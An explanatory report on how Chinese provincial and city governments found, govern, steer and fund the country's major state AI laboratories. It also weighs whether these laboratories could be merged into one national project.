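# Local-government sponsorship and regional rivalry among Chinese state AI laboratories

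## Local governments and their AI laboratories

Local governments are the main backers of China's best-known state laboratories for artificial intelligence (AI). In March 2023, soon after the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, The Diplomat's *The Future of State-Sponsored AI Research in China* asked whether the state would "consolidate these regional labs into a national AI research system" as the technology matured, but did not answer the question.

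"Consolidate" could mean coordination, in which the laboratories would share tasks, standards or computing power but keep their separate owners and leaders. It could also mean a merger, which would move their staff, assets and leadership to one controlling body. Local sponsorship presumably matters far more for a merger, since some city or province would lose an institute it had founded and paid for. When outside observers discuss a merger, they mostly have in mind a single national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do.

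### The five main laboratories

| Laboratory | City | Founded | Founders and main partners | Main field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang Lab | Hangzhou | 2017 | Zhejiang province, Zhejiang University, Alibaba | Network computing, AI, information security |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Shenzhen | 2018 (provincial launch in December 2017) | Guangdong province and Shenzhen city | Network communications, cyberspace, AI computing |
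| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Beijing | 2018 | Beijing's science commission and Haidian District, with universities and companies | Basic AI research, large models |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) | Beijing | 2020 | Zhu Songchun, with the Beijing government, the science ministry, Peking University and Tsinghua University | AGI by methods other than very large language models |
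| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai | 2020 | Shanghai city government (the launch report names no formal founders) | AI theory and key technologies, AI safety |

Zhejiang Lab is the best documented case. Zhejiang Provincial Government's *关于成立之江实验室的通知* (2017), the founding notice issued on 21 August, named the province, Zhejiang University and the technology company Alibaba as joint funders. The university and Alibaba were to be the laboratory's two "cores", with other universities, institutes and companies attached as outlying "points". The notice also committed the province to winning national laboratory status in network information. The central government designates only a small number of national laboratories, which rank well above any laboratory a province can create alone. When Zhejiang Lab opened on 6 September, the head of its advisory committee, Lu Yongxiang, predicted that it would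 become one, according to China Daily's *Zhejiang sets up new AI research lab* (2017).

Peng Cheng Laboratory is almost certainly the same body as a Shenzhen laboratory for cyberspace science and technology that Guangdong, the province that contains Shenzhen, launched on 22 December 2017. That laboratory was one of Guangdong's first four provincial laboratories, which are large research bodies that a province designates and mainly supports. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2017) reported that it would rely mainly on the Shenzhen campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology and have many partners, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, two state-owned industrial groups, Huawei, ZTE and Tencent. Zhang (2018), in *Industrial clusters to form at HQ base*, reported that it moved to a site in the city's Nanshan District in July 2018. Neither report used the name Peng Cheng. However, *Peng Cheng Lab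 (鹏城实验室)*, a profile by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, states that the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set up Peng Cheng in 2018, and the laboratory's own recruitment text, *鹏城实验室与高校联合培养博士研究生国家专项计划*, lists cyberspace as one of its three research directions. In that text the laboratory also describes itself as approved by the central authorities and does not mention its local founders.

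BAAI opened on 14 November 2018. The science minister, Wang Zhigang, and Beijing's mayor, Chen Jining, attended, which is why some accounts, including The Diplomat's, credit the ministry and the city jointly. Sources closer to the event emphasize the local governments' role. Beijing Daily, in an article on the city government's website, named the municipal science commission and Haidian District as the bodies that launched BAAI. Deng's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy* (2018) likewise said that the city and the district directed and supported it. The ministry's role is clearer in the AI action plan that Beijing issued the same day, which Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018) described as guided by the ministry and the city together. BAAI also brought in Peking and Tsinghua universities and companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi, ByteDance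 and Meituan, according to the news site Huanqiu.

Two years later the Beijing city government backed a second institute in the same district, with a different scientific approach. According to BIGAI's *迈向通用人工智能* (2026), Zhu Songchun, a computer-vision researcher who had taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China in September 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Peking University's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the Beijing government and the science ministry as supporters, and Peking and Tsinghua universities as collaborators. The Chinese term in the institute's name, 通用人工智能, sometimes means only general-purpose AI, but here it means artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, from CSET, a research centre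 at Georgetown University, described BIGAI as unique among Chinese laboratories in openly taking AGI as its sole mission. BIGAI pursues AGI through what Zhu calls "small data, big tasks", drawing on cognitive science and developmental psychology, and has chosen not to build the very large language models for which BAAI became known.

Shanghai's acting mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled the Shanghai AI Laboratory on 11 July 2020, at the close of the city's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference. *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020), a report of the ceremony, names no founding bodies. The city's role is plain from the setting, but the laboratory has preferred to present itself in national terms. Its recruitment material uses the phrase "national-level new-type research institute", and its then director, Tang Xiaoou, called it a new national research institution centred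 in Shanghai in a statement published by the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK).

All five laboratories are officially labelled "new-type R&D institutions" (新型研发机构), which have mixed backers and looser staffing and spending rules than traditional state institutes. Zhejiang Provincial Government's *浙江省人民政府办公厅关于加快建设高水平新型研发机构的若干意见* (2020) described the attraction for a local sponsor as several kinds of investor, flexible hiring, and a format that the central government had already said it would support. Zhejiang wanted 300 such institutions by 2022, so the five in the table are the top of a much larger group. Shenzhen also backed the International Digital Economy Academy, led by the former Microsoft executive Harry Shum. In 2020 Zhejiang founded four more provincial laboratories, as Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou to build four major labs* (2020) announced.

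### How local government works in China

China is a unitary state, so its provinces, unlike American states, have no constitutionally protected powers of their own. Beijing and Shanghai are cities with provincial rank. Shenzhen and Hangzhou are cities inside provinces, so a laboratory in either city can have two layers of local government above it. ("Beijing" here means the municipality, not the national leadership.) At every level, a Communist Party committee sits alongside the government, and its secretary outranks the governor or mayor. This is why the provincial Party secretary unveiled the nameplate at Zhejiang Lab, and why Guangdong's Party secretary and governor both came to launch the four laboratories there.

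The Party's central leadership appoints provincial Party secretaries and governors, as well as the mayors of Beijing and Shanghai, and moves them between regions. Chen Jining, who attended BAAI's opening as mayor of Beijing, became Party secretary of Shanghai in 2022, moving from one laboratory's sponsor to another's. Officials whose next posting depends on the central leadership can hardly defend a local institute against its explicit orders, which weakens the argument that local sponsorship would block a merger.

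The central leadership can appoint and remove local officials, but it depends on the budgets those officials run for a good part of the funding. Local governments do most of the public spending in China, including spending on research, schools, hospitals and roads, and they pay for it partly from their own revenue and partly from central transfers. Even institutions that the central government designates rely on local money. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission, the city's research-funding body, reports providing steady matching funds, which add to central funding, for the three national laboratories in Shanghai and the Shanghai sites of two others. It also helps to build their permanent premises.

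Local governments also have room to decide how national policy applies in their territory. In 2018 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a general instruction to strengthen basic research. Shenzhen Municipal Government's *深圳市关于加强基础科学研究的实施办法* (2018), issued that December in response, set two spending targets for 2022: research and development (R&D) was to reach 4.28 per cent of the city's economic output, and basic research 4.1 per cent of that R&D spending. Zhejiang Provincial Government's *浙江省人民政府关于全面加强基础科学研究的实施意见* (2019) instead set targets for institutions, with ten provincial laboratories and a hundred new-type R&D institutions planned by the same year. AI policy followed a similar course. The State Council published a national AI plan in July 2017, and Shanghai issued its own implementing rules before the end of the year. In Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's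 *上海市人工智能产业发展“十四五”规划* (2021), officials still wrote of an AI "highland" specific to Shanghai. Beijing issued rules for new-type R&D institutions early in 2018, and Huanqiu carried remarks by BAAI's first director, Huang Tiejun, describing the academy's first year as an experiment under those rules.

### Why there are several laboratories

According to The Diplomat, Chinese technology companies think about short-term profit and look to the state to pay for big technological leaps. In its account, the state decided in 2020 to do the fundamental research itself, and chose regional laboratories backed by rich city governments over a few national ones. This is a reasonable explanation of why public money went into AI research, but it explains the regional form less well. The dates do not quite fit either, since three of the five laboratories already existed by the end of 2018. The explanation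 also credits the central government with a design, but the notice that created Zhejiang Lab records a decision by the provincial government, and in Guangdong the provincial leadership drew up the programme and had four cities organise it. It is probably more accurate to say that the central government allowed and encouraged regional laboratories than that it chose them.

The founding documents contain no argument for several laboratories over one, so the central government's reasons for allowing this have to be inferred. The most likely reason is that local founding let it try out several laboratories at others' expense. In December 2017, Guangdong's governor, Ma Xingrui, called the provincial laboratories a "reserve team" for national laboratories and told the cities that they were responsible for building them and securing the money. The province would start each one only when it was ready.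 The central government could promote a laboratory that did well, while the city would bear most of the loss if it did badly. In *Researches on Construction System and Relevant Suggestions of Provincial Laboratories in China*, Song, Zhong and colleagues (2022) defined provincial laboratories as platforms that provinces build for national strategic objectives and for their own needs, which fits this reading. They also found difficulties in how provinces were building the laboratories, and recommended better design from the top and clearer lines of responsibility.

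Geography must have played some part too. Alibaba was in Hangzhou, Huawei and Tencent were in Shenzhen, and the two leading universities were in Beijing's Haidian District. Local governments could bring together partners who were already neighbours, whereas a single national institute would have had to move people or manage them at a distance. The arrangement was also familiar, since Chinese research policy had involved decades of decentralisation and local experiment. MERICS's *Controlling the innovation chain* (2023) traces this history to the belief that markets allocate resources better than governments do.

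MERICS argued more broadly, however, that this period was ending. By late 2023 the central government had cut the number of project-based funding programmes and sharply slowed the approval of new laboratories, and the research system was becoming more hierarchical. The sponsors of the five laboratories founded them in the last years of the looser regime and now run them under different expectations, which makes the question The Diplomat raised in 2023 more pressing than it was then.

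### The laboratories' place in Chinese AI

China's strongest AI models in 2026 come mainly from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the state laboratories hold only part of the country's AI capacity. Around 2021, BAAI's Wudao, with more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), could be taken for the leading Chinese model, and Beijing Daily presented it as the country's first home-grown model on that scale. As late as the winter of 2024–25, MERICS's *Profile* of the Shanghai laboratory called state-backed laboratories "frontrunners" in advanced AI development. That judgement soon became outdated, as DeepSeek, a private company, released its R1 model in January 2025. The Diplomat had expected companies of this kind to wait for the state to make the breakthrough and then sell the results.

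Some of the laboratories have become suppliers to the companies. Peng Cheng built its Cloud Brain II computing platform with Huawei, using Huawei's processors, and Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020) gave the target as 1,000 petaflops, or a billion billion calculations a second. Huawei and Baidu have trained language models on Peng Cheng's machines, according to MERICS, and the laboratory has since helped to run DeepSeek's R1 on Chinese-made chips. A merger of all five laboratories would put those machines and several thousand researchers and engineers in one organization, but it would not include the teams that build the country's best models.

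## Who owns, governs and directs the laboratories

To merge the five laboratories, the central government would have to take them over from their present owners, but for most of them, ownership is hard to establish, partly because the official labels overlap. "New-type R&D institution" describes a way of running a research body, while "provincial laboratory" and "national laboratory" are ranks that a province or the central government confers. A single laboratory can have all three labels, as Peng Cheng does.

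### Legal categories

The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology set out the general rules for new-type institutions in its *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* (2019), after Zhejiang Lab, Peng Cheng and BAAI had opened. Under these rules, a new-type institution is an independent legal entity that its founders may register as a company, a private non-profit or a public institution (事业单位), the usual legal form of a Chinese university or hospital. Government departments create and lead public institutions and normally pay for at least part of their work, but the staff are not civil servants.

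When an institution has several funders, the ministry wants it to have a council that includes the funders, outside experts and people from the institution. The council chooses the director and approves the development plan, the annual work plan, the budget and the pay scheme. The director manages research and daily business and answers to the council. Within those limits, the institution can pick its own research topics, form and break up teams, recruit openly and pay market salaries. It must also set up a Communist Party organization to provide "political guidance".

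The founder is mainly responsible for supporting the institution. Local governments may add buildings, equipment, staff housing and operating funds, and may adjust their help according to how well the institution performs. The central government has no particular obligation to support the institution, although the institution may apply for national research projects. The ministry also specifies that "the entity that establishes the institution can dissolve it". Taken at face value, this means that the province or city that founded a laboratory decides whether to close it or transfer it, unless a higher authority intervenes.

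The ministry's rules allow founders to register new-type institutions as public institutions. The introduction to the English translation of the rules describes new-type institutions as not state-run, which may be true of some of the smaller ones but poorly describes the five laboratories here.

Provincial laboratories have a clearer chain of command. Song and colleagues reconstructed the usual procedure: the province makes the overall design, a city drafts a plan and applies, the province reviews and approves the plan, the city builds the laboratory, and both governments later check the results. A governor or mayor usually chairs the council, and the director is usually a member of a national academy or another well-known scientist. By September 2022 more than twenty provinces had created over a hundred of these laboratories, but the central government had issued no comprehensive rules for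 them, and only a few provinces had written their own.

The provincial laboratories formally had full control of their staff, money, premises and intellectual property. But Song and colleagues found that the laboratories and their lead and partner institutions had not settled who was responsible for what or who should benefit, and that they shared resources badly as a result.

How a director gets the job is rarely public. One well-described case comes from Shenzhen, where the structural biologist Yan Nieng took over another of Guangdong's provincial laboratories in March 2023. *Yan Nieng Was Appointed as the Director of Shenzhen Bay Laboratory* (Shenzhen Bay Laboratory, 2023) reports that the talent team of the municipal committee recommended her, a provincial leadership group for high technology agreed, and a coordination team for the laboratory's development approved. City and provincial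 officials then read the decision out to the staff. No council appears in that sequence. If other laboratories work the same way, a council with the formal right to choose the director may only be confirming a candidate whom officials have already agreed on.

National laboratories belong to the central government's own top tier. In a 2017 plan that Song and colleagues quote, the science ministry and two other central departments defined them as forces that embody the national will and as a core support of national security. A revised science law of 2022 also promised them stable support. Wu and Wu (2025), in *Research on the construction path of national laboratories under the new national system*, interviewed staff and partners of the laboratories and described their governance as still in an exploratory phase. They wanted a national law to define the rights and duties of the laboratories'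 sponsors, their managers and the laboratories themselves as legal entities. The proposal implies that these can be three different parties, and that their respective rights and duties were still not clear enough in mid-2025.

| | New-type R&D institution | Provincial laboratory | National laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner or founder | Any mix of governments, universities and companies | A city with the province's approval, often with partners | Central government designates it; the rights of sponsors and managers need clearer definition |
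| Who appoints the director | The council, in principle | City and provincial bodies, in the Shenzhen Bay case | Unclear |
| Who has to fund it | The founder, with help from project income | Province and city | Central government, with local matching funds |
| Freedom to spend | Council approves the budget; market salaries allowed | Wide on paper, disputed in practice | Wide in Shanghai, where the city has given up detailed control |

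The categories differ least in their freedom to spend, and much more in who can create or take away a laboratory. Shanghai has tried a "lump sum plus negative list" for research money at its national laboratories, under which a laboratory receives a total and may spend it on anything except a list of forbidden uses. Huanqiu reported that the city adopted the same negative-list approach for new-type R&D institutions in general.

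### Zhejiang Lab's founders and council

In its founding notice of August 2017, the Zhejiang Provincial Government described Zhejiang Lab as a "mixed-ownership" research institution. The term comes from the reform of state companies, where it means that state and private investors hold shares in the same firm. The laboratory's joint funders were the province, a private company and a university under the central Ministry of Education, so the central government was indirectly involved from the start.

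The notice does not specify what each founder owned. It contains no shareholdings, division of costs or list of council seats, and it does not identify who appoints the director or the laboratory's legal form. If the founders registered the laboratory as a non-profit, the ministry's later rules would bar them from taking dividends, and their "ownership" would consist of a say in how the laboratory runs.

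According to the notice, the director answers to a council. Xu Qiang, Ding Shuai and Liu Zhengkun (2025) write in *借鉴企业管理核心理念，健全中国科研院所治理体系* that the director works under a Party committee in most state research institutes, while a director under a council is the main form outside the state sector. Zhejiang therefore gave a laboratory that it had created by government decision the governing form of a non-state institute. A council suits a laboratory whose funders include Alibaba and a university, since a Party committee has no seats for outside investors. The practical difference may be modest if the council's chair is the governor or a mayor, as in most provincial laboratories.

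The province also set the laboratory's five research directions: future network computing, a broadly applicable form of AI, information security, sensing and interconnection, and smart manufacturing. Big data and cloud computing were to be the foundation for all five. The province wanted the laboratory to gain national status, and said it was targeting fields in which the central government planned national laboratories or major projects while building on Zhejiang's existing research strengths. Cloud computing was also one of Alibaba's main businesses. The agenda therefore combined national priorities with local industry before the laboratory had hired anyone, in a way that is hard to separate.

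### BAAI, BIGAI and Peng Cheng

Less is documented about the two Beijing institutes. According to accounts of BAAI's launch, the city and Haidian District set it up. The academy started out under Beijing's rules for new-type R&D institutions, so it most likely has a council and a director who answers to the council. The launch accounts do not identify the academy's owner, the council's members or who appoints the director.

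BIGAI's ownership and governance are even less clear. Peking University lists the institute's backers, and CSET describes an elite team managed by Zhu Songchun, but neither identifies an owner, a council or an appointing body. Unlike most directors, Zhu founded his institute, so its sponsors were backing his programme from the start. That presumably gives him more freedom than a scientist whom officials bring in to run a laboratory they have already designed.

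Peng Cheng has the most complicated position of the five because it has changed rank. It almost certainly began as one of Guangdong's first provincial laboratories, a programme that the province led and the host cities organized, according to Guangzhou Daily (2017). Shenzhen Municipal Government's *深圳市国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), the city's economic plan for 2026 to 2030, lists it as "Pengcheng National Laboratory", separately from the provincial and city laboratories.

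Peng Cheng had already described itself in similar terms in a recruitment text from about 2022. The text mentions the lab's approval by the central authorities and repeats the 2017 plan's definition of a national laboratory as an institution that combines the breakthrough, leading and platform types. This wording alone is weak evidence, because Zhejiang used almost the same words in 2017 for what it hoped Zhejiang Lab would become. The Shenzhen plan is much stronger evidence because it is a formal government document that the city's people's congress approved in February 2026.

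The laboratory has national rank, but local government still has a role in it. In the same plan, Shenzhen commits to building up the national laboratory and finishing Cloud Brain III, the next version of its computing platform. The recruitment text advertises 145,000 square metres of offices, a future campus of about 136 hectares, which is a lot of land in a city as crowded as Shenzhen, and the laboratory's right to assess its own staff for national, provincial, city and district talent schemes. The central government has approved Peng Cheng, but two local governments founded it and one of them, Shenzhen, is still building it. MERICS names Gao Wen as director, but none of these documents shows which of the three governments could remove him.

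### The status of the Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai is hard to assess because the city supports three national laboratories and two branch bases (sites of national laboratories from other cities) but does not name them. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission gave these figures in its report for 2024 and again a year later.

The 2024 report also mentions management tasks entrusted to the city, but the commission does not list them or say who assigned them. Most likely the central government keeps formal control of a national laboratory and passes part of the everyday administration to Shanghai. Alongside these tasks, the commission describes practical services such as residence permits for researchers, rented housing, school places for their children and steady operating money. The city's role therefore seems to be more to provide housing and services than to direct the laboratory.

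Shanghai seems to be giving up financial control while paying more. In 2024 it was testing lump-sum funding with a negative list. A year later the commission reported that it had given the national laboratories full autonomy over their funds and increased its spending on their tasks and staff. A sponsor that pays without directing the spending has less influence than the size of its contribution suggests. It can still threaten to pay less, but that would be awkward for a city that has accepted duties toward a national institution.

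The commission's reports do not make clear whether the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also called Pujiang Laboratory, is one of the city's three national laboratories. Two details hint that it is. The laboratory has long presented itself as a national-level institution. The commission also credits the city's national laboratories with leading alliances in brain–computer interfaces, new drugs and AI for science. The last of these would suit an AI laboratory well, although other institutions in Shanghai could also lead it.

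Other documents either count against national status or are inconclusive. The city's acting mayor unveiled the laboratory, according to He (2020), and when the commission issued a joint grant call with it in April 2025, it used the name "Shanghai AI Laboratory" and no national title. The laboratory could still have national status. Chinese institutions quite often operate under two names, one for each official identity, and "Pujiang" could be the name of a national laboratory that shares staff and buildings with the municipal one. National status seems more likely than not, but the evidence is circumstantial.

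Whether the Shanghai AI Laboratory is a national laboratory matters for a merger. If it is, the central government already has a formal claim on two of the five laboratories, Shanghai and Peng Cheng. If it is not, the city of Shanghai could argue that, having founded the laboratory, it alone can dissolve it.

### How sponsors influence research

A seat on the council gives the most direct influence, since the council approves the annual work plan and budget. Choosing the director probably matters more, because the council meets only occasionally while the director decides every week which teams to expand and whom to hire. The Party secretary's influence is the hardest to judge. In an ordinary state institute the Party committee outranks the director, but the science ministry's rules for new-type institutions require only a Party organization that gives political guidance and secures the Party's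 leadership. How much such an organization restrains a director with a strong scientific reputation surely varies between laboratories.

Sponsors also decide which laboratories are important enough for government planning. Shanghai's policy on new-type R&D institutions, as Huanqiu summarized it, separates those with strategic tasks from those set up by private backers. For the strategic ones, government departments draw up the plans and specify how the city will establish and support each institution. An official of the science commission said Shanghai had previously solved many of these institutions' problems one at a time, by special arrangement. Written rules should make a laboratory's support more predictable, and they also give the city a regular occasion to review the results of its funding.

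Evaluation can also steer laboratories toward government priorities. Song and colleagues designed criteria for evaluating provincial laboratories, drawing partly on schemes that some provinces had already adopted. The first criterion is how well a laboratory's direction fits the strategic needs of the country and the province. They also proposed that governments use the results to decide on later projects and funding. A director who expected to be evaluated this way would need little instruction to follow those priorities.

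Assigned tasks can limit even what a laboratory's doctoral students research. In 2021 Peng Cheng Laboratory and the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen offered thirty doctoral places in fields such as mathematics, physics and robotics. Under the laboratory's admissions notice, *2021年南方科技大学-鹏城实验室联合培养博士研究生专项计划招生简章* (2021), students would take their courses at the university and do their thesis research as part of the major national projects that the laboratory had taken on. They could choose their supervisors, but their thesis topics had to fit within those projects.

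### Shanghai's 2025 grant call

Grant calls reach researchers outside the laboratory. On 30 April 2025 the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission and the Shanghai AI Laboratory jointly published *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知*, a call for basic research on general-purpose large models. The term 通用人工智能 in the title can mean AGI, but "general-purpose AI" is the better translation here because the topics are ordinary problems in current model research.

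The call has nine research directions:

- robots that explore their surroundings and teach themselves new skills
- models that keep improving themselves, alone or in groups
- better reasoning in scientific tasks
- long-range planning by AI agents
- model designs that make it possible to trace where an answer came from
- ways to get more value out of low-quality training data
- control of robot arms by force as well as position
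- efficient understanding of long videos
- detection and tracing of AI-generated content

The organizers would support at most two projects in each of the first nine directions, with 500,000 yuan each for the year from July 2025. After that year, one project per direction could win a second phase worth a million yuan if the evaluators rated it excellent. A tenth direction offered up to three grants of no more than 250,000 yuan each for surveys and interviews on how well the programme was managed. If every place were filled, both phases together would cost about 19 million yuan, or roughly 2.6 million dollars. That would buy too little computing power to train a competitive large model, so the grants are better suited to university groups with an idea to test.

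The commission signed the call for proposals, but applicants had to deliver five printed copies of each proposal to the laboratory's office in person, over five days in May. Their budgets had to follow the laboratory's rules for basic research funds. Once a project had passed review, the laboratory would negotiate with the team over what the project should produce, its targets and how to test the results. A team that could not reach agreement would be treated as having given up the grant. The commission left the method of review for a later announcement, so it is unclear who picked the winners.

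In this programme, the city used the laboratory to steer other researchers. The laboratory acted as a small funding agency and could shape the work of university groups around its own interests, though it might otherwise have been competing for the money itself. Every applicant had to be an organization registered in Shanghai, so a group at BAAI or Peng Cheng could not apply unless it had a registered entity in the city.

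Local industry seems to have shaped a minority of the call's nine directions, and the simplest explanation for the rest is that the laboratory's scientists wrote them. In the AI section of its annual report for the same year, the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission lists new measures for embodied AI (AI that controls robots or other physical machines), AI in manufacturing, computing services and open-source software. Two of the nine directions concern robots, and embodied AI was also among the eight fields in which the city selected new municipal key laboratories that year. None of the nine is specifically about manufacturing, computing clusters or open source. The direction on generated content fits the laboratory's interest in AI safety, and most of the others could appear on the agenda of any leading AI laboratory.

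The city's interest also had national political backing. During a visit in the same month, Xi Jinping urged Shanghai to take the lead in every aspect of AI development and governance, according to Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026). The visit probably came too late to influence a call with nine worked-out directions, but it shows why a research agenda is hard to label "local" or "national". Once the country's leader has urged a city to lead in AI, all its AI work is also a national mission, including work it would have done anyway to help its own companies.

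### Shenzhen's goals and BIGAI's choice

Shenzhen's instructions are blunter. The Shenzhen Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau's *2026年深圳市科技创新局部门预算* (2026) lists goals for the year alongside the spending. One is for the national laboratory to produce more landmark results in fields such as 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. Another commits the city to winning three "battles" in information technology: for a domestic AI computing ecosystem, for AI agents that run on phones and other devices, and for an alliance around the open-source version of Huawei's HarmonyOS operating system and the RISC-V chip design.

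Peng Cheng is clearly involved in the computing battle, although the bureau does not assign it to the laboratory by name. Under the five-year plan, Cloud Brain III will join high-performance AI chips into one very large cluster for research on the theory and training of huge neural networks. The plan also includes work to improve Huawei's Ascend chips and build an open-source community around them. Huawei, the laboratory's partner on Cloud Brain II, is based in Shenzhen.

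This looks like a city using a national laboratory to help its largest technology company, but the central government wants much the same thing. American export controls have made domestic AI chips a national priority, and Huawei is the leading Chinese supplier. The 6G goal also fits both local and national interests, since Huawei and ZTE both sell network equipment. One of Peng Cheng's research groups already listed the theory and key technologies of 6G networks as its subject in the recruitment text from about 2022. Either the bureau took over an aim that the scientists already had, or both were following the same national plan.

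Peng Cheng hosts one of China's most advanced cyber ranges, a simulated network for practising attack and defence. MERICS reports that the military is believed to train there, and that Fang Binxing, the engineer known as the father of China's internet censorship system, was behind its creation. No Shenzhen company needs the facility, so national security is the most likely reason for it. Other work reflects Gao Wen's own interests. He wants to redesign the "city brain", a system for managing a city through its data, so that it uses less computing power and works more like the human brain and retina. Peng Cheng's agenda therefore combines national missions, local industry's needs and Gao's interests. National missions appear to carry the most weight, and local industry benefits because so much of the relevant industry is nearby.

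In the five-year plan, Shenzhen promises a local version of the "new whole-of-nation system" (新型举国体制), the official name for concentrating state and market resources on chosen technologies. It also wants major projects that local government initiates and the central government supports. The bureau sets money aside for research tasks that central and local bodies tackle together. A city that proposes a national project and pays part of the cost has a good chance of getting one that suits it.

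BIGAI is the clearest example of scientists choosing their own research direction. It deliberately pursued a "small data, big task" approach as an alternative to very large language models. Local industry can hardly explain that choice, because when BIGAI opened in 2020, Beijing already had BAAI working on large models in the same district, and nearby companies would soon want such models too. As far as anyone can tell, the central government did not impose the approach either. Zhu seems to have lobbied the central government instead. He told high-level state bodies that his project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite under Mao.

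Beijing may plausibly have let Zhu choose a technical route because it had already backed the mainstream approach at BAAI. With an institute on each route, the city would benefit whichever succeeded and had little reason to interfere with either. If so, Zhu's freedom depended partly on having a rich sponsor with two institutes, and it would be less secure in a single national project whose leaders had to pick one route. In its plan, Shenzhen promises leading scientists more power over hiring, money, equipment and the choice of technical route, but the city's promise would not bind whoever ran a merged laboratory.

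## How public money reaches the laboratories

The more of a laboratory's costs a city or province pays, the harder it should be for anyone else to take that laboratory over. How much the sponsors pay is difficult to establish, because official budgets rarely name a laboratory and the widely circulated estimates of individual laboratories' annual budgets usually cite no source. Official documents do show which channels the money takes, and they include a few sums that narrow the range of plausible estimates.

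### The main channels

The simplest channel is a direct appropriation, which a government assigns to an institution in its annual budget without making it compete. It can pay for salaries, electricity and other recurring costs. Zhejiang province spent 2.726 billion yuan, a little under 400 million dollars, on "laboratories and related facilities" in 2023, according to the provincial Department of Finance's accounts for that year, *浙江省2023年一般公共预算收支决算表*. Zhejiang Lab presumably received a good part of that, but the figure covers every laboratory that the provincial treasury supports.

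Local governments provide matching funds, as Shanghai does for its national laboratories, after the central government designates an institution or awards a project. A city that seeks national status for a laboratory is therefore also taking on part of the cost. Zhejiang has a similar arrangement with its own cities and counties. Its finance and science departments set out the terms in *浙江省科技发展专项资金管理办法* (2025), the rules for the province's research grants. A locality proposes most of the topics for a joint project, raises the money and commits to a sum when it applies. Each project should normally cost at least 50 million yuan, with public budgets at all levels covering no more than 30 per cent.

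Laboratories can also apply for competitive grants, but these are too small to run a laboratory on. Zhejiang's grant rules cap provincial funding at 10 million yuan for an ordinary major project and about 1 million for a grant from the provincial natural science fund. In 2023 the province spent more on laboratories than 270 grants of the larger size would have provided.

Grants also suit computing-heavy research rather badly. A grant holder in Zhejiang can claim overheads, which the host institution has wide freedom to spend, but the province calculates them on direct costs minus equipment. A project with 6 million yuan of direct costs would receive 1.75 million in overheads if it bought no equipment, but only 0.9 million if it spent half of those costs on equipment.

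The province will not normally pay for work that already has central or other provincial funding. It makes exceptions for institutions with stable support and for projects that several levels of government fund together. Where the rules set no amount, the province can follow the agreements it has signed with its partners in joint institutions. Zhejiang Lab is an obvious candidate for such individually negotiated funding, although the rules do not mention it. A laboratory can also provide grant money, as in Shanghai's 2025 call for research on large models.

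Buildings can take a large share of a sponsor's money while a campus is under construction. Zhejiang spent 82 per cent of its 2023 budget for laboratories and related facilities, which implies a planned sum of about 3.3 billion yuan and an underspend of about 600 million. The provincial finance department attributed this mainly to paying for the research area in Zhejiang Lab's second phase as construction progressed. If that explains more than half of the underspend, the province had budgeted at least 300 million yuan for this site that year. The estimate is rough, but sums in official accounts can rarely be tied to any one of the five laboratories.

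Land is harder to value. The Shenzhen Municipal Government's draft city budget, *深圳市2026年本级政府预算（草案）* (2026), projects 50.12 billion yuan of income in 2026 from selling rights to use state-owned land. A city that gives a laboratory a free site gives up some income of this kind, but the gift may never appear as spending.

Sponsors can also provide computers directly, such as Cloud Brain III in Shenzhen, or provide access to them. Separately, Shenzhen's government is putting 200 million yuan into a city-owned technology company in 2026 for a project that combines supercomputing with AI computing. Spending on such machines is a poor measure of support for a laboratory's own research, because other organizations use them too. When Huawei and Baidu train models at Peng Cheng, for example, part of the public spending on its computers in effect subsidizes those companies.

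Finally, laboratories can win projects from central ministries and funds. Little of this money seems to pass through local science budgets. The Shenzhen Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau expects only 59.55 million yuan from higher levels of government in 2026, or 0.6 per cent of its budget, and most of that is a general central grant for local science. Central project money presumably goes straight to the institution that does the work. If so, a city's budget is a poor guide to how much its laboratory depends on the central government.

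Central support that passes through local accounts can be erratic. Zhejiang spent 2.1 million yuan under its "high-technology research" heading in 2023, 6.4 per cent of the previous year's figure, mainly because central subsidies had fallen.

### Why government investment funds are different

Chinese cities also announce large investment funds for advanced technology, but these buy stakes in companies rather than fund laboratories. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission reported in its review of 2024 that the city had set up a Future Industries Fund of 10 billion yuan. That is more than the commission's entire annual budget, but the fund's money is to be invested over several years.

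Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, used company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents to study how the state behaves as an investor in AI companies. Their case studies included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and iFlytek. They found that the state or its entities typically hold a minority stake and influence strategy through board seats and preferred shares, while private managers, often the founders, run the business. They acknowledge that public documents cannot reveal every channel of state influence, so their findings are better evidence of how the formal arrangements work than of how much pressure officials apply.

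A fund that owns shares may later sell them, perhaps at a profit, while a city that pays a laboratory's salaries gets research, prestige and some influence, but nothing it can sell. If the central government wanted to take over a company, it could in principle buy a city's stake at an agreed price. A public or non-profit laboratory has no shares to buy, so the government would have to compensate the city in another way, such as with a national project or a promise to keep the laboratory where it is.

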